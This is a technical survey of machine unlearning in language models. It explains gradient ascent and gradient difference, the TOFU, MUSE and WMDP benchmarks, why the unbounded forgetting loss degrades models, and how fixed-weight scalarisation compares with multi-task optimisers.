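# Gradient-difference and multi-task methods for unlearning in language models

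## What unlearning asks of a language model and how success is measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Language models learn to predict the next word from enormous collections of text, and in doing so they learn material that someone later wants removed, such as a home address, a copyrighted novel or a laboratory protocol. The usual way to remove it is a short extra round of training that makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text while keeping it good at predicting everything else. Gradient difference is the simplest version of this method. Multi-task methods treat the two aims as competing tasks and control more closely how much each one changes the model.

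People want data removed from language models for different reasons. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and does not want a chatbot to answer questions about them. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds copyright lawsuits against AI developers and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, under which people can demand the deletion of their data. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is concerned with knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers train models to refuse requests for such knowledge, but users find ways around the refusals, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it.

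The sure way to remove a text from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch. For a large model, each deletion request then requires another pass over trillions of tokens (the words and word fragments into which a model splits text). Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who request deletion 31 days apart. If the law allows 30 days for each request, the developer can't wait and handle both with one retraining run.

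Retraining still sets the standard. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, define exact unlearning by the condition

$$A(D \setminus D_f) =_d R(D, A(D), D_f),$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full data, $D_f$ the part to forget and $R$ the unlearning procedure. The sign $=_d$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The definition needs distributions because training involves chance: two runs on the same data with different random seeds end in different models. Methods for large language models settle for an approximation, and researchers judge it by comparing the behaviour of the unlearned model with that of a retrained one.

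In practice, even the retrained model is a substitute for one trained from scratch. Lee and colleagues take a base model that has never seen the relevant texts and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on all of them to produce the model that has something to forget. To produce the retrained model, they fine-tune a second copy of the base model without the texts to forget. Nobody repeats the first stage of training, which takes far more compute, so the knowledge to remove is always something the model learned last and briefly. Such knowledge may well be easier to undo than knowledge from the first stage.

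### Losses, gradients and the effect of one step

The forget set holds the texts whose influence should be removed, and the retain set holds the texts on which performance should be preserved. The standard measure of how well a model predicts a text is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the text's tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A token's loss is 0 when $p = 1$, 0.69 when $p = 0.5$, and 4.6 when $p = 0.01$, and it has no upper limit. If $L_F$ is the loss on the forget set and $L_R$ is the loss on the retain set, the goal of unlearning is to raise $L_F$ while keeping $L_R$ low.

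A model's parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient of a loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. The gradients of $L_F$ and $L_R$ are $g_F$ and $g_R$. One training step replaces $\theta$ by $\theta - \eta u$, where $u$ is the update direction and the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Ordinary training lowers a loss by taking $u$ to be its gradient.

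For any loss $L$ with gradient $g$, a small step changes the loss by about

$$L(\theta - \eta u) - L(\theta) \approx -\eta \, g^\top u.$$

The inner product $g^\top u$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the two directions broadly agree, and then the loss falls. This first-order estimate is the start of a Taylor expansion, and Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024) write out the next term in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*. That term is $(\eta^2/2)\, u^\top H u$, where the matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves. Because it grows with the square of the learning rate, the first-order estimate is accurate for small steps but can be badly wrong for large ones.

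Gradient ascent (GA) is forgetting with no retain term. It minimises $-L_F$, so its update direction is $u = -g_F$ and the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, g_F.$$

By the estimate, this step raises $L_F$ by about $\eta \|g_F\|^2$, as intended, and changes $L_R$ by about $\eta \, g_R^\top g_F$. If that inner product is positive, forgetting one set also damages the other, so the two objectives conflict. Some conflict is hard to avoid because, as Bu and colleagues point out, the forget set also contains ordinary grammar, and a model that gets worse at predicting the forget set may get worse at grammar.

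GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds the retain loss with the opposite sign:

$$\min_\theta \; c\,L_R - (1-c)\,L_F, \qquad u = c\,g_R - (1-c)\,g_F.$$

With $c = 0$ this is gradient ascent, with $c = 1$ it is ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, and the plain version has $c = 0.5$. Other researchers write the same objective as $-L_F + \lambda L_R$. The two forms agree when $\lambda = c/(1-c)$, apart from an overall factor that the learning rate can absorb, so $\lambda = 1$ is the plain version again. For $u = g_R - g_F$ the estimate gives

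$$\Delta L_R \approx -\eta\,(\|g_R\|^2 - g_R^\top g_F), \qquad \Delta L_F \approx \eta\,(\|g_F\|^2 - g_R^\top g_F).$$

Neither bracketed expression has to be positive, so a retain term in the objective does not guarantee that the retain loss falls. In practice, GradDiff often severely damages the model.

Papers differ in the sign they give the forgetting gradient. Bu and colleagues define $g_F$ as the gradient of the loss $L_F$ and subtract it, a convention also used below. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead use the gradient of the forget objective $f$, which the method minimises. For gradient ascent $f = -L_F$, so their forgetting gradient is $-g_F$. The same conflict therefore appears as a positive inner product under one convention and a negative one under the other. *GRU* also has a plus sign before the step in its first-order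 estimate but a minus sign in its update rule, which is confusing when checking the algebra.

### Where GradDiff comes from

Papers on language models usually credit GradDiff to Liu, Liu and Stone, although the objective $-L_F + L_R$ does not appear in their paper. Liu and colleagues studied systems that learn a series of image-classification tasks and must later forget some of them. Their method trains each temporary task in a separate copy of the network and deletes the copy on request, which is exact but uses extra memory. They also report that merely lowering performance on the removed data is not private, because the poor performance can reveal that the system once learned the task.

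Maini and colleagues wrote the formula down for language models in 2024, citing the earlier paper, and made it one of four baselines in their benchmark. They required compute to scale only with the size of the forget set, so their version draws one random retain example for each forget example. Later benchmarks reused the baseline under various names. Lee and colleagues list it as gradient ascent with "gradient descent on the retain set", and other papers shorten it to GDiff or GD.

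### TOFU: forgetting invented authors

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, tests whether a model can forget facts about invented authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 such authors, 4,000 pairs in all, from assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and the parents' professions. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all the pairs, then tries to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them, which cover 2, 10 or 20 authors. The invented authors did not appear in any model's pretraining data, so the experimenter knows that the model learned about them in fine-tuning, although *OBLIVIATE* (2025) notes that GPT-4's own knowledge may have leaked into the profiles.

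Model utility, one of TOFU's two main scores, covers three sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the size of the last two sets as 100 and 117 questions. For each set, Maini and colleagues compute the probability of the correct answer, a truth ratio, and ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer, and measures how much of the text that series covers. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting numbers, so a single very low number pulls it down sharply. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

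Forget quality, the other headline score, needs the truth ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrased right answer}},$$

with every probability adjusted for the length of the answer. The paraphrase matters because a model can lose the exact wording it trained on and still favour the right answer over the wrong ones. Maini and colleagues compute this ratio for every forget question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, then asks whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same source. Forget quality is the p-value of that test, so high is good. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

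That threshold is somewhat unreliable because a high p-value means only that the test found no difference. A test on the 40 questions of the smallest forget set will miss gaps that a test on 400 would detect, so forget quality is not comparable across splits. Even with this less sensitive test, none of the four baselines reached 0.05 on the smallest split. Some did on the larger splits, but those models had become unusable.

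The comparison with a retrained model also explains why the target for ROUGE-L is not zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU's questions before it was fine-tuned on the authors, and 0.98 afterward. Even a model that has never seen the authors produces some of the same wording as the correct answers, so a successful method would bring the score back to roughly its level before fine-tuning. TOFU remains in wide use, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for the field.

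### MUSE: forgetting news and novels

Lee and colleagues built MUSE from real text. In the News part, a model must forget one set of BBC articles published after August 2023 (0.8 million tokens) and retain another set (1.6 million tokens). In the Books part, it must forget the Harry Potter novels and retain articles about them from a fan encyclopedia, so the forget and retain sets share characters and plots.

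Verbatim memory (VerbMem) measures how closely the model reproduces a forget text. The experimenter gives the model the opening of the text and uses ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the original. Knowledge memory (KnowMem) uses ROUGE-L to score the model's answers to questions about the content. KnowMem should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set, where it measures utility.

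Privacy leakage (PrivLeak) asks whether an outsider could tell that the model once trained on the forget set. The outsider uses a membership test called Min-K% Prob, which relies on the fact that models usually have a lower loss on texts they trained on. Pair each forget text with a text the model has never seen, and let AUC be the share of pairs in which the test gives the forget text the higher loss-based score. Guessing gives 0.5. Then

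$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

A strongly negative value means that the forget texts are still too familiar. A strongly positive value means that their loss has become abnormally high, which gives them away just as surely. The results on News, in per cent, show how these scores have to be read together:

| Model | VerbMem, forget set | KnowMem, forget set | PrivLeak | KnowMem, retain set |
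|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |

Gradient ascent achieves the lowest possible memory scores and nearly ideal privacy, but it leaves the model useless. Presumably the model predicts forget texts and unseen texts about equally badly, and PrivLeak measures only the difference between them. GradDiff comes close to the retrained model on knowledge of the forget set but loses half of what it should have kept. It also does badly on privacy. Its PrivLeak is 108.1 per cent, close to the maximum of about 113 per cent set by the retrained model's AUC of 0.47, so the test separates forget texts from unseen ones almost perfectly.

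*GROM* (2026) also reports PrivLeak values above 100 for GradDiff on News. *EvoMU* (2026) notes that Min-K% Prob can vary a good deal with the sample of texts, so the exact figures need some caution. Lee and colleagues also found that utility fell further with larger forget sets and with successive removal requests.

### WMDP: forgetting hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) targets a whole field of knowledge. It has expert-written four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, with 3,668 in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* and 4,157 in another version. The questions cover knowledge that is related to dangerous knowledge or a precursor to it, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would spread what unlearning is meant to remove.

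The model never trains on the WMDP questions. Li and colleagues use research papers from PubMed as the forget set for biology and documents from GitHub for cybersecurity, and leave chemistry out of the unlearning experiments. For the retain set, they use Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as a stand-in for general text instead of using the rest of the training data. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy on WMDP is near 25 per cent, the level of guessing, with little loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

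Their own method, which alters the model's internal activations instead of raising the loss, lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent and its MMLU score from 58.5 to 57.0. Although the MMLU average fell only slightly, accuracy dropped sharply on the virology and computer security questions, the subjects closest to what the model was meant to forget.

WMDP has no retrained model to compare with, so accuracy at the level of guessing shows that the model no longer picks the right answers, but not that it resembles a model that never read the material. TOFU and MUSE are meant to measure that resemblance. Researchers still use WMDP in much the same form. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses it with Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. Li and colleagues also applied their method to a model with 34 billion parameters, but they did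 not run the competing methods on it. The experiments on GradDiff and its competitors use models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, and it is still unclear whether their results carry over to much larger models.

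## Why the forgetting gradient takes over

GradDiff combines a retain gradient $g_R$ and a forgetting gradient $g_F$ with fixed weights, but their lengths change during training. Both are short at the start because fine-tuning has just fitted the model to both sets of texts. As the model forgets, $g_F$ tends to grow, while $g_R$ stays short until the model has lost some of what it should keep, so $g_F$ can soon make up almost all of the update.

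### A loss with no upper limit

Ordinary training slows down by itself because the cross-entropy loss cannot fall below 0 and its gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's predictions approach certainty. Gradient ascent has no such end point because the forget loss can always rise further, so the run ends only when the experimenter stops it. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) attributes the collapse of models under gradient ascent to this "inherently divergent nature", and Reisizadeh and colleagues also attribute the method's poor utility to its unbounded loss.

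An unlimited loss would do less harm if its slope levelled off, but the slope gets steeper. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and let $p$ be the probability of the one that actually comes next. The gradient of the loss with respect to the two logits is

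$$\big(-(1-p),\; 1-p\big), \qquad \text{with length } \sqrt{2}\,(1-p).$$

| Probability of the actual token | Loss | Length of the gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.40 |

Forcing the probability down from 0.99 to 0.01 therefore makes the gradient about a hundred times larger, which speeds up forgetting. If the logits were themselves the parameters and the steps were small, getting from 0.99 to 0.5 would take about 18 times as many steps as getting from 0.5 to 0.01. The loss would barely change for most of the run and then rise suddenly.

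A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the result is nearly the same. The length of the gradient then lies between $1-p$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, depending on whether the remaining probability spreads over many tokens or sits on a single one. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, consider the case where it all goes to one wrong token and the gradient approaches a vector with 1 at that token and −1 at the actual one, which has length $\sqrt{2}$. So the gradient on the logits is bounded, but it does not fade as forgetting proceeds. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, classify GradDiff in the same way and contrast it with forgetting losses whose gradient vanishes once a token becomes improbable.

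### From logits to parameters

Training changes the logits only by changing the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient on the parameters is the gradient on the logits multiplied by the sensitivity of each logit to each parameter. This sensitivity depends on the network and can grow or shrink during training. In the last layer, for instance, the logits are $z = Wa$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $a$ holds the activations from the layer below. The norm of the gradient with respect to $W$ is the norm of the gradient on the logits times $\|a\|$.

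Garg and colleagues use this structure to prove that if ascent drives the loss to infinity, either the weights or the activations must grow without limit, because the logits $z = Wa$ must also go to infinity. If the activations stay bounded, the weights diverge. If the activations are unbounded, the gradient becomes arbitrarily long at some steps, because its length is $\|a\|$ times a factor that no longer shrinks.

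The theorem covers plain feedforward networks under pure ascent and assumes the loss goes to infinity. Many unlearning experiments probably violate that assumption. They use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to some of the layers, usually not the last one. Most language models also rescale the activations just before the last layer. With $W$ frozen and $\|a\|$ roughly fixed, the logits are bounded, though the bound may be far too high to protect the model.

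In the *Stable Forgetting* experiments, however, weights and gradients did become excessively large under GradDiff with LoRA, and they grew much faster in the feedforward layers than in the attention layers. Garg and colleagues then passed the low-rank additions through a bounded function, such as a sine, and report that GradDiff trained stably with ordinary cross-entropy on models from 125 million to 8 billion parameters. This is better evidence that the growth causes the instability than observing the growth alone, since removing the growth also removed the instability. It isn't conclusive, because the bound also limits how far the model can move in any direction.

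Bu and colleagues recorded gradient norms while training Phi-1.5 on TOFU with their method, NGDiff, which divides each gradient by its norm. The forgetting gradient had the smaller effective learning rate, so it must have had the larger norm.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports instead that gradient norms shrank significantly late in unlearning and that forgetting slowed. This would be expected from a forgetting loss that fades. It could conceivably also happen under plain ascent, because a layer that rescales its input passes back a smaller gradient when that input is large. The hundredfold growth in the gradient on the logits follows from the loss function alone, but growth in the gradient on the parameters also depends on the network and the method, and few measurements have been published so far.

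### When the retain loss starts to rise

How much longer does the forgetting gradient have to be before it does damage? Let $\phi$ be the angle between the two gradients, so that $g_R^\top g_F = \|g_R\|\,\|g_F\|\cos\phi$. For GradDiff with equal weights, the first-order estimate of the change in the retain loss then becomes

$$\Delta L_R \approx \eta\,\|g_R\|\,\big(\|g_F\|\cos\phi - \|g_R\|\big),$$

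and the retain loss rises when

$$\|g_F\|\cos\phi > \|g_R\|.$$

When the component of the forgetting gradient along the retain gradient is longer than the retain gradient itself, the forgetting term raises the retain loss more than the retain term lowers it. Two gradients of equal length never meet this condition, at any angle. At 60 degrees, where the cosine is 0.5, the forgetting gradient must be more than twice as long as the retain gradient. If it is a hundred times as long, any angle below about 89.4 degrees meets the condition.

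The opposite failure is also possible. If $\|g_R\|\cos\phi > \|g_F\|$, the forget loss falls and the model gets better at predicting the texts it should forget.

Damage to the retain set lengthens $g_R$, and this gives GradDiff a brake that gradient ascent lacks. Unfortunately, the brake acts late. Suppose that the network passes both logit gradients on to the parameters at the same strength, that $\cos\phi = 0.3$, and that the forget tokens have fallen to a probability of 0.01. The retain gradient balances the forgetting gradient only when

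$$\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_R) = 0.3 \times 1.40,$$

which gives $p_R \approx 0.70$. Retain tokens that once had a probability of 0.99 have lost more than a quarter of it before their loss stops rising. A weight $\lambda$ on the retain loss changes the condition to $\|g_F\|\cos\phi > \lambda\|g_R\|$, so a larger weight makes the brake act earlier.

Alternating between the two objectives does not avoid the problem. *UNO* (2025), a paper on generative models, gives examples of catastrophic forgetting both under pure ascent and when ascent steps alternate with descent steps on the retain set. This is unsurprising because a small ascent step followed by a small descent step moves the parameters almost exactly as far as one combined step.

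The damage also extends to texts in neither set. *Confess What You Know* (2026) applies the first-order estimate to an arbitrary dataset $D$ and finds that an ascent step changes the loss on $D$ by about $\eta\, g_D^\top g_F$, where $g_D$ is the gradient of that loss. GradDiff adds $-\eta\, g_D^\top g_R$ to this change, which lowers the loss only if $D$ has something in common with the retain set. The forgetting gradient can therefore damage knowledge that the retain set does not represent, with little to offset it.

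All of this depends on $\cos\phi$ being positive, and there is a general reason to expect that it often is. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) argues that forget and retain data are statistically dependent, so changing the model's performance on one also changes its performance on the other. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, for example, raising its loss inevitably harms performance on unseen test data too. The paper also shows that in logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network, combined descent and ascent can move steadily away from the retrained model and end up further from it than the original model was.

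### Damage through curvature

Suppose instead that the two gradients are orthogonal, so that $\cos\phi = 0$ and forgetting does no harm to first order. A long step can still raise the retain loss through the second-order term. If $g_F$ is much longer than $g_R$, that term depends almost entirely on $g_F$, and

$$\Delta L_R \approx -\eta\,\|g_R\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_F^\top H_R\, g_F,$$

where the matrix $H_R$ describes how the retain loss curves. Let $\kappa = g_F^\top H_R\, g_F / \|g_F\|^2$ be its curvature in the forgetting direction. If $\kappa$ is positive, the retain loss rises whenever

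$$\eta > \frac{2\,\|g_R\|^2}{\kappa\,\|g_F\|^2}.$$

A forgetting gradient ten times as long lowers the largest harmless learning rate by a factor of a hundred.

A model that fits the retain set well is near a minimum of the retain loss, where the loss is almost flat and $g_R$ is therefore short. A short step in any direction barely changes the loss, but a long one raises it. The angle between the gradients is a poor guide to the loss further away, so curvature may matter more than the angle for such a model.

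The argument needs $\kappa$ to be positive, and Bu and colleagues provide some support for this. They fitted parabolas to the losses of Phi-1.5 on TOFU and found that the curvature along the update direction was positive in most iterations, though they note that it need not always be. They also found that the forget loss curves upward, so it rises faster as the step gets longer. Choosing the learning rate to maximise $L_F$ would therefore make it infinite, and the retain loss would rise as well.

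### What Adam and gradient clipping correct

So far the length of each step has been proportional to the length of the gradient. In practice researchers mostly use Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step for each parameter separately. Adam keeps a running average of the parameter's recent gradients and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares. If every gradient became a hundred times longer, the numerator and denominator would both grow a hundredfold, and the step would settle at its previous size. Gradient clipping, a cruder safeguard, multiplies the update $u$ by $\tau/\|u\|$ if it is longer than a threshold $\tau$.

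Gradient clipping and Adam both control the overall scale of the update, but they act after GradDiff has subtracted one gradient from the other. If the gradients are orthogonal, with $\|g_R\| = 1$ and $\|g_F\| = 100$, clipping their difference to length 1 shrinks the forgetting part from 100 to about 1 and the retain part from 1 to about 0.01. The step is much shorter and may do less damage through curvature, but the ratio between the two parts is still 100 to 1. Adam rescales each parameter separately, so the retain gradient can still determine the update to parameters where the forgetting gradient is small, but the forgetting gradient determines the direction wherever it is much larger.

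Pure ascent will ruin a model even with steps of roughly constant size if they keep going in a harmful direction. Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to extremely large gradient updates, but they trained with AdamW, which largely cancels the growth of the gradient. Gradient ascent still reduced model utility on TOFU to 0.00 for both Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B after five epochs (passes through the forget set). Adam also removes the slow start that ascent would have without it, because it enlarges the tiny early gradients to the usual step size.

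Changing the ratio requires treating the two gradients differently before combining them. The simplest way is to use a smaller step size for forgetting. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) notes that ascent can make training unstable and sets the forgetting step size to $\eta_f = c\,\eta_r$, where $\eta_r$ is the step size on the retain set and $c$ is less than 1.

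### How far models collapse

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran gradient ascent and GradDiff on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using ten epochs, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and equal weights for GradDiff. They obtained these scores for forgetting 5 and 10 per cent of the authors:

| Model | Forget quality, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 5% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.1 × 10⁻²² | 0.60 | 0.60 |
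| Retrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GA | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻²³⁹ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 3.8 × 10⁻²¹⁹ | 0.52 | 0.49 |

By this measure, both methods left the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning. Three of the four scores for these methods are the lowest possible p-values. With 200 questions for each model, the minimum for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is $2/\binom{400}{200} \approx 1.94 \times 10^{-119}$, which requires that the two sets of truth ratios do not overlap at all. With 400 questions the minimum is about $1.06 \times 10^{-239}$, which is the score for gradient ascent on the larger split. Gradient ascent pushes the probabilities of answers about the authors to extremes that would never occur in a model that simply hadn't learned about them, such as the retrained one.

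GradDiff kept most of the model's utility in this experiment, as one would expect if the retain gradient acts as a brake, but it overshot on the forget set as badly as pure ascent. The same paper includes sample answers from its experiments on MUSE News. Asked a question from the retain set about how many years ago a couple had retired to Cyprus, the model trained with gradient ascent produced only a row of dots, while the GradDiff model began with the correct number, 20, and then kept repeating the word "the".

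Other experimenters have found much milder damage. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) report in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* that gradient ascent on the 5 per cent split lowered utility only from 0.63 to 0.56 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.63 to 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B. But these models had not forgotten much. On exact memorisation, which measures how much of the original answers a model reproduces, Llama-2-7B still scored 0.92, compared with 1.00 before unlearning and 0.67 for the retrained model. GradDiff lowered its exact memorisation to 0.64 and its utility to 0.36. GradDiff did less harm to Llama-3.1-8B, leaving utility at 0.55, but it also removed less of the memorised text, leaving exact memorisation at 0.72. These results are consistent with the account above. If ascent has no end point, the damage depends on how far the run has gone when it stops, and the gradient ascent runs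 in this study apparently stopped early.

The same recipe can also affect models very differently. Bu and colleagues applied equal-weight GradDiff to five models on the 10 per cent split and measured utility as the ROUGE-L score on questions about the retained authors. In Phi-1.5, Falcon-1B, GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B, verbatim memory of the forget set fell below 0.03, but utility fell from about 1.00 to between 0.25 and 0.32. GradDiff had almost no effect on Mistral-7B, where verbatim memory stayed at 0.95 and utility at 0.94.

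Yin and colleagues found a similar unevenness across three sizes of Llama-3. They measured the gap in log-probability between the correct token and the most likely alternative, at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. Only one of the 42 combinations of method and model size, GradDiff on the 8-billion-parameter model, pushed this gap below the retrained model's level, and the model's general utility collapsed in the process. They treated pure ascent separately because it made the gap fall without limit and utility collapse within tens of steps.

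GradDiff is very sensitive to the learning rate because the outcome depends on how far training goes. In ordinary training, a model with a moderately lower learning rate mainly takes longer to reach a similar loss. In unlearning with Adam, the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far the model moves, and there may be no natural stopping place. In preliminary experiments, Bu and colleagues ran equal-weight GradDiff at several learning rates and found substantial differences in the losses and ROUGE scores. For their main experiments they tried rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ and trained for 15 epochs, whereas Wang and colleagues trained for five epochs on TOFU at $10^{-5}$ or $2 \times 10^{-5}$. A low score for GradDiff in a published comparison may therefore partly reflect the learning rate and number of epochs chosen for it.

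## The case for one weighted sum with well-chosen weights

Most of the failures described above come from GradDiff with equal weights, and there is no particular reason to weight the two losses equally. If the forgetting gradient is too strong, the obvious remedy is to reduce its weight. On this view, GradDiff only needs a well-chosen weight, and the more elaborate methods mostly make up for a badly chosen one.

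### Two objectives and one trade-off

Bu and colleagues treat unlearning as two tasks, minimising $L_R$ and maximising $L_F$. Usually no single model is best at both, so the experimenter has to choose among compromises.

A model dominates another if its retain loss $L_R$ is no higher, its forget loss $L_F$ is no lower, and at least one of the two is better. Suppose model A has $L_R = 0.1$ and $L_F = 2$, model B has 0.1 and 3, and model C has 0.3 and 5. B dominates A, but neither B nor C dominates the other. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, and the Pareto optimal models form the Pareto front.

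Scalarisation turns the two objectives into one by a weighted sum:

$$S_c(\theta) = c\,L_R(\theta) - (1-c)\,L_F(\theta).$$

This is the GradDiff objective from before, with equal weights at $c = 0.5$. At $c = 0.9$ the retain loss counts nine times as much as the forget loss. The scalarisation is static if $c$ stays the same throughout training.

If $0 < c < 1$, every global minimiser $\theta^*$ of $S_c$ is Pareto optimal. Suppose some $\theta'$ dominated $\theta^*$. Then $L_R(\theta') \le L_R(\theta^*)$ and $L_F(\theta') \ge L_F(\theta^*)$, with at least one strict inequality. Both weights are positive, so $S_c(\theta') < S_c(\theta^*)$, which contradicts the choice of $\theta^*$. Trying many values of $c$ should therefore give many points on the front. The result can fail when a weight is zero. At $c = 1$, for example, two models can share the lowest retain loss while one has a higher forget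 loss and so dominates the other.

### Fixed weights in ordinary multi-task learning

The best evidence for fixed weights comes from models that learn several tasks at once, with no unlearning involved. Researchers have proposed many optimisers for this setting that recompute the weights or alter the gradients at each step. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared five of these optimisers with plain weighted sums. They trained translation models from English into French and Chinese and varied the share of French examples from 10 to 90 per cent. Changing the share has the same effect on average as changing the weight, because the expected loss is the sum of each task's loss weighted by its share of the examples.

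With the same batch size and number of steps, and a learning rate tuned for each method, every specialised optimiser ended on the trade-off curve traced by fixed weights. In most runs the optimisers' weights barely changed during training, so these methods were in effect using fixed weights too. When Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had far less training data, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave better test results on both languages than any specialised optimiser.

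Xin and colleagues attribute much of the gain reported in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. They simulated researchers who try only three learning rates, and found that results varied six to seven times as much (in standard deviation) with the choice of those three rates as with the random seed. A new method can therefore seem better merely because its grid happened to include a good learning rate.

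Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, went further and defended the unweighted sum. With standard safeguards against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping, the unweighted sum matched specialised multi-task optimisers on image classification and reinforcement learning. They suggest that those optimisers work partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do.

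The claim about equal weights has held up less well than the claim about tuned ones. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, tested both on harder problems and measured the average change in performance compared with training a separate model for each task:

| Problem | Equal weights | Chosen fixed weights | Best specialised optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping digits | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
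| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Molecules, eleven properties | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Good fixed weights came close to the best optimiser on all three problems. However, Gama and Grassi obtained those weights by first running a specialised optimiser and averaging the weights it had used, so they showed that good weights exist but not how to find them with little computation. Fixed weights could also give unstable results, and one set for the molecules gave anywhere from about −50 to −95 per cent.

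They also found that equal weights worked well when the tasks' gradients broadly agreed and badly when they did not. Unlearning is probably one of the hard cases, since it raises the loss on one set of texts while lowering it on a similar set.

The weighted sum is simple and takes little computation. Kurin and colleagues explain that it needs one backward pass (the computation that yields a gradient), whereas most specialised optimisers need one for each task. In the translation experiments, one such optimiser slowed training from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. The saving is smaller in unlearning, because the forget and retain losses use different texts and each text needs its own pass however the gradients are combined. Bu and colleagues count the operations and find that keeping the two gradients separate requires no extra arithmetic. Storing a second 16-bit gradient does take about 14 gigabytes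 of memory if all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model are trainable, but very little with LoRA.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over

None of these multi-task experiments includes a loss that training pushes up without limit, and the theory depends on there being none. If every objective is convex (bowl-shaped), each point on the Pareto front can be reached with some choice of weights, and Xin and colleagues note that no algorithm can then beat a well-chosen sum trained to convergence. Unlearning violates this condition even for a model as simple as logistic regression, where $L_F$ is convex and the objective $-L_F$ is therefore an upside-down bowl.

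More basically, the sum may have no minimiser. If a model can keep making one token of the forget set less likely without changing its predictions on the retain set, then $L_F$ grows without bound while $L_R$ stays fixed, and $S_c$ falls towards minus infinity for every $c$ below 1. The proof above is still valid, but there is no $\theta^*$ for it to apply to. There is no Pareto front either, because another model can always make the token slightly less likely at the same retain loss.

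Limits on a real model's logits may mean that a minimiser exists after all, but it would presumably lie near those limits, far beyond any sensible amount of forgetting. Experimenters stop training long before that point, so the curve traced by a sweep over $c$ also depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the result covers only the global minimum, which training may not reach, and use it to guide algorithm design.

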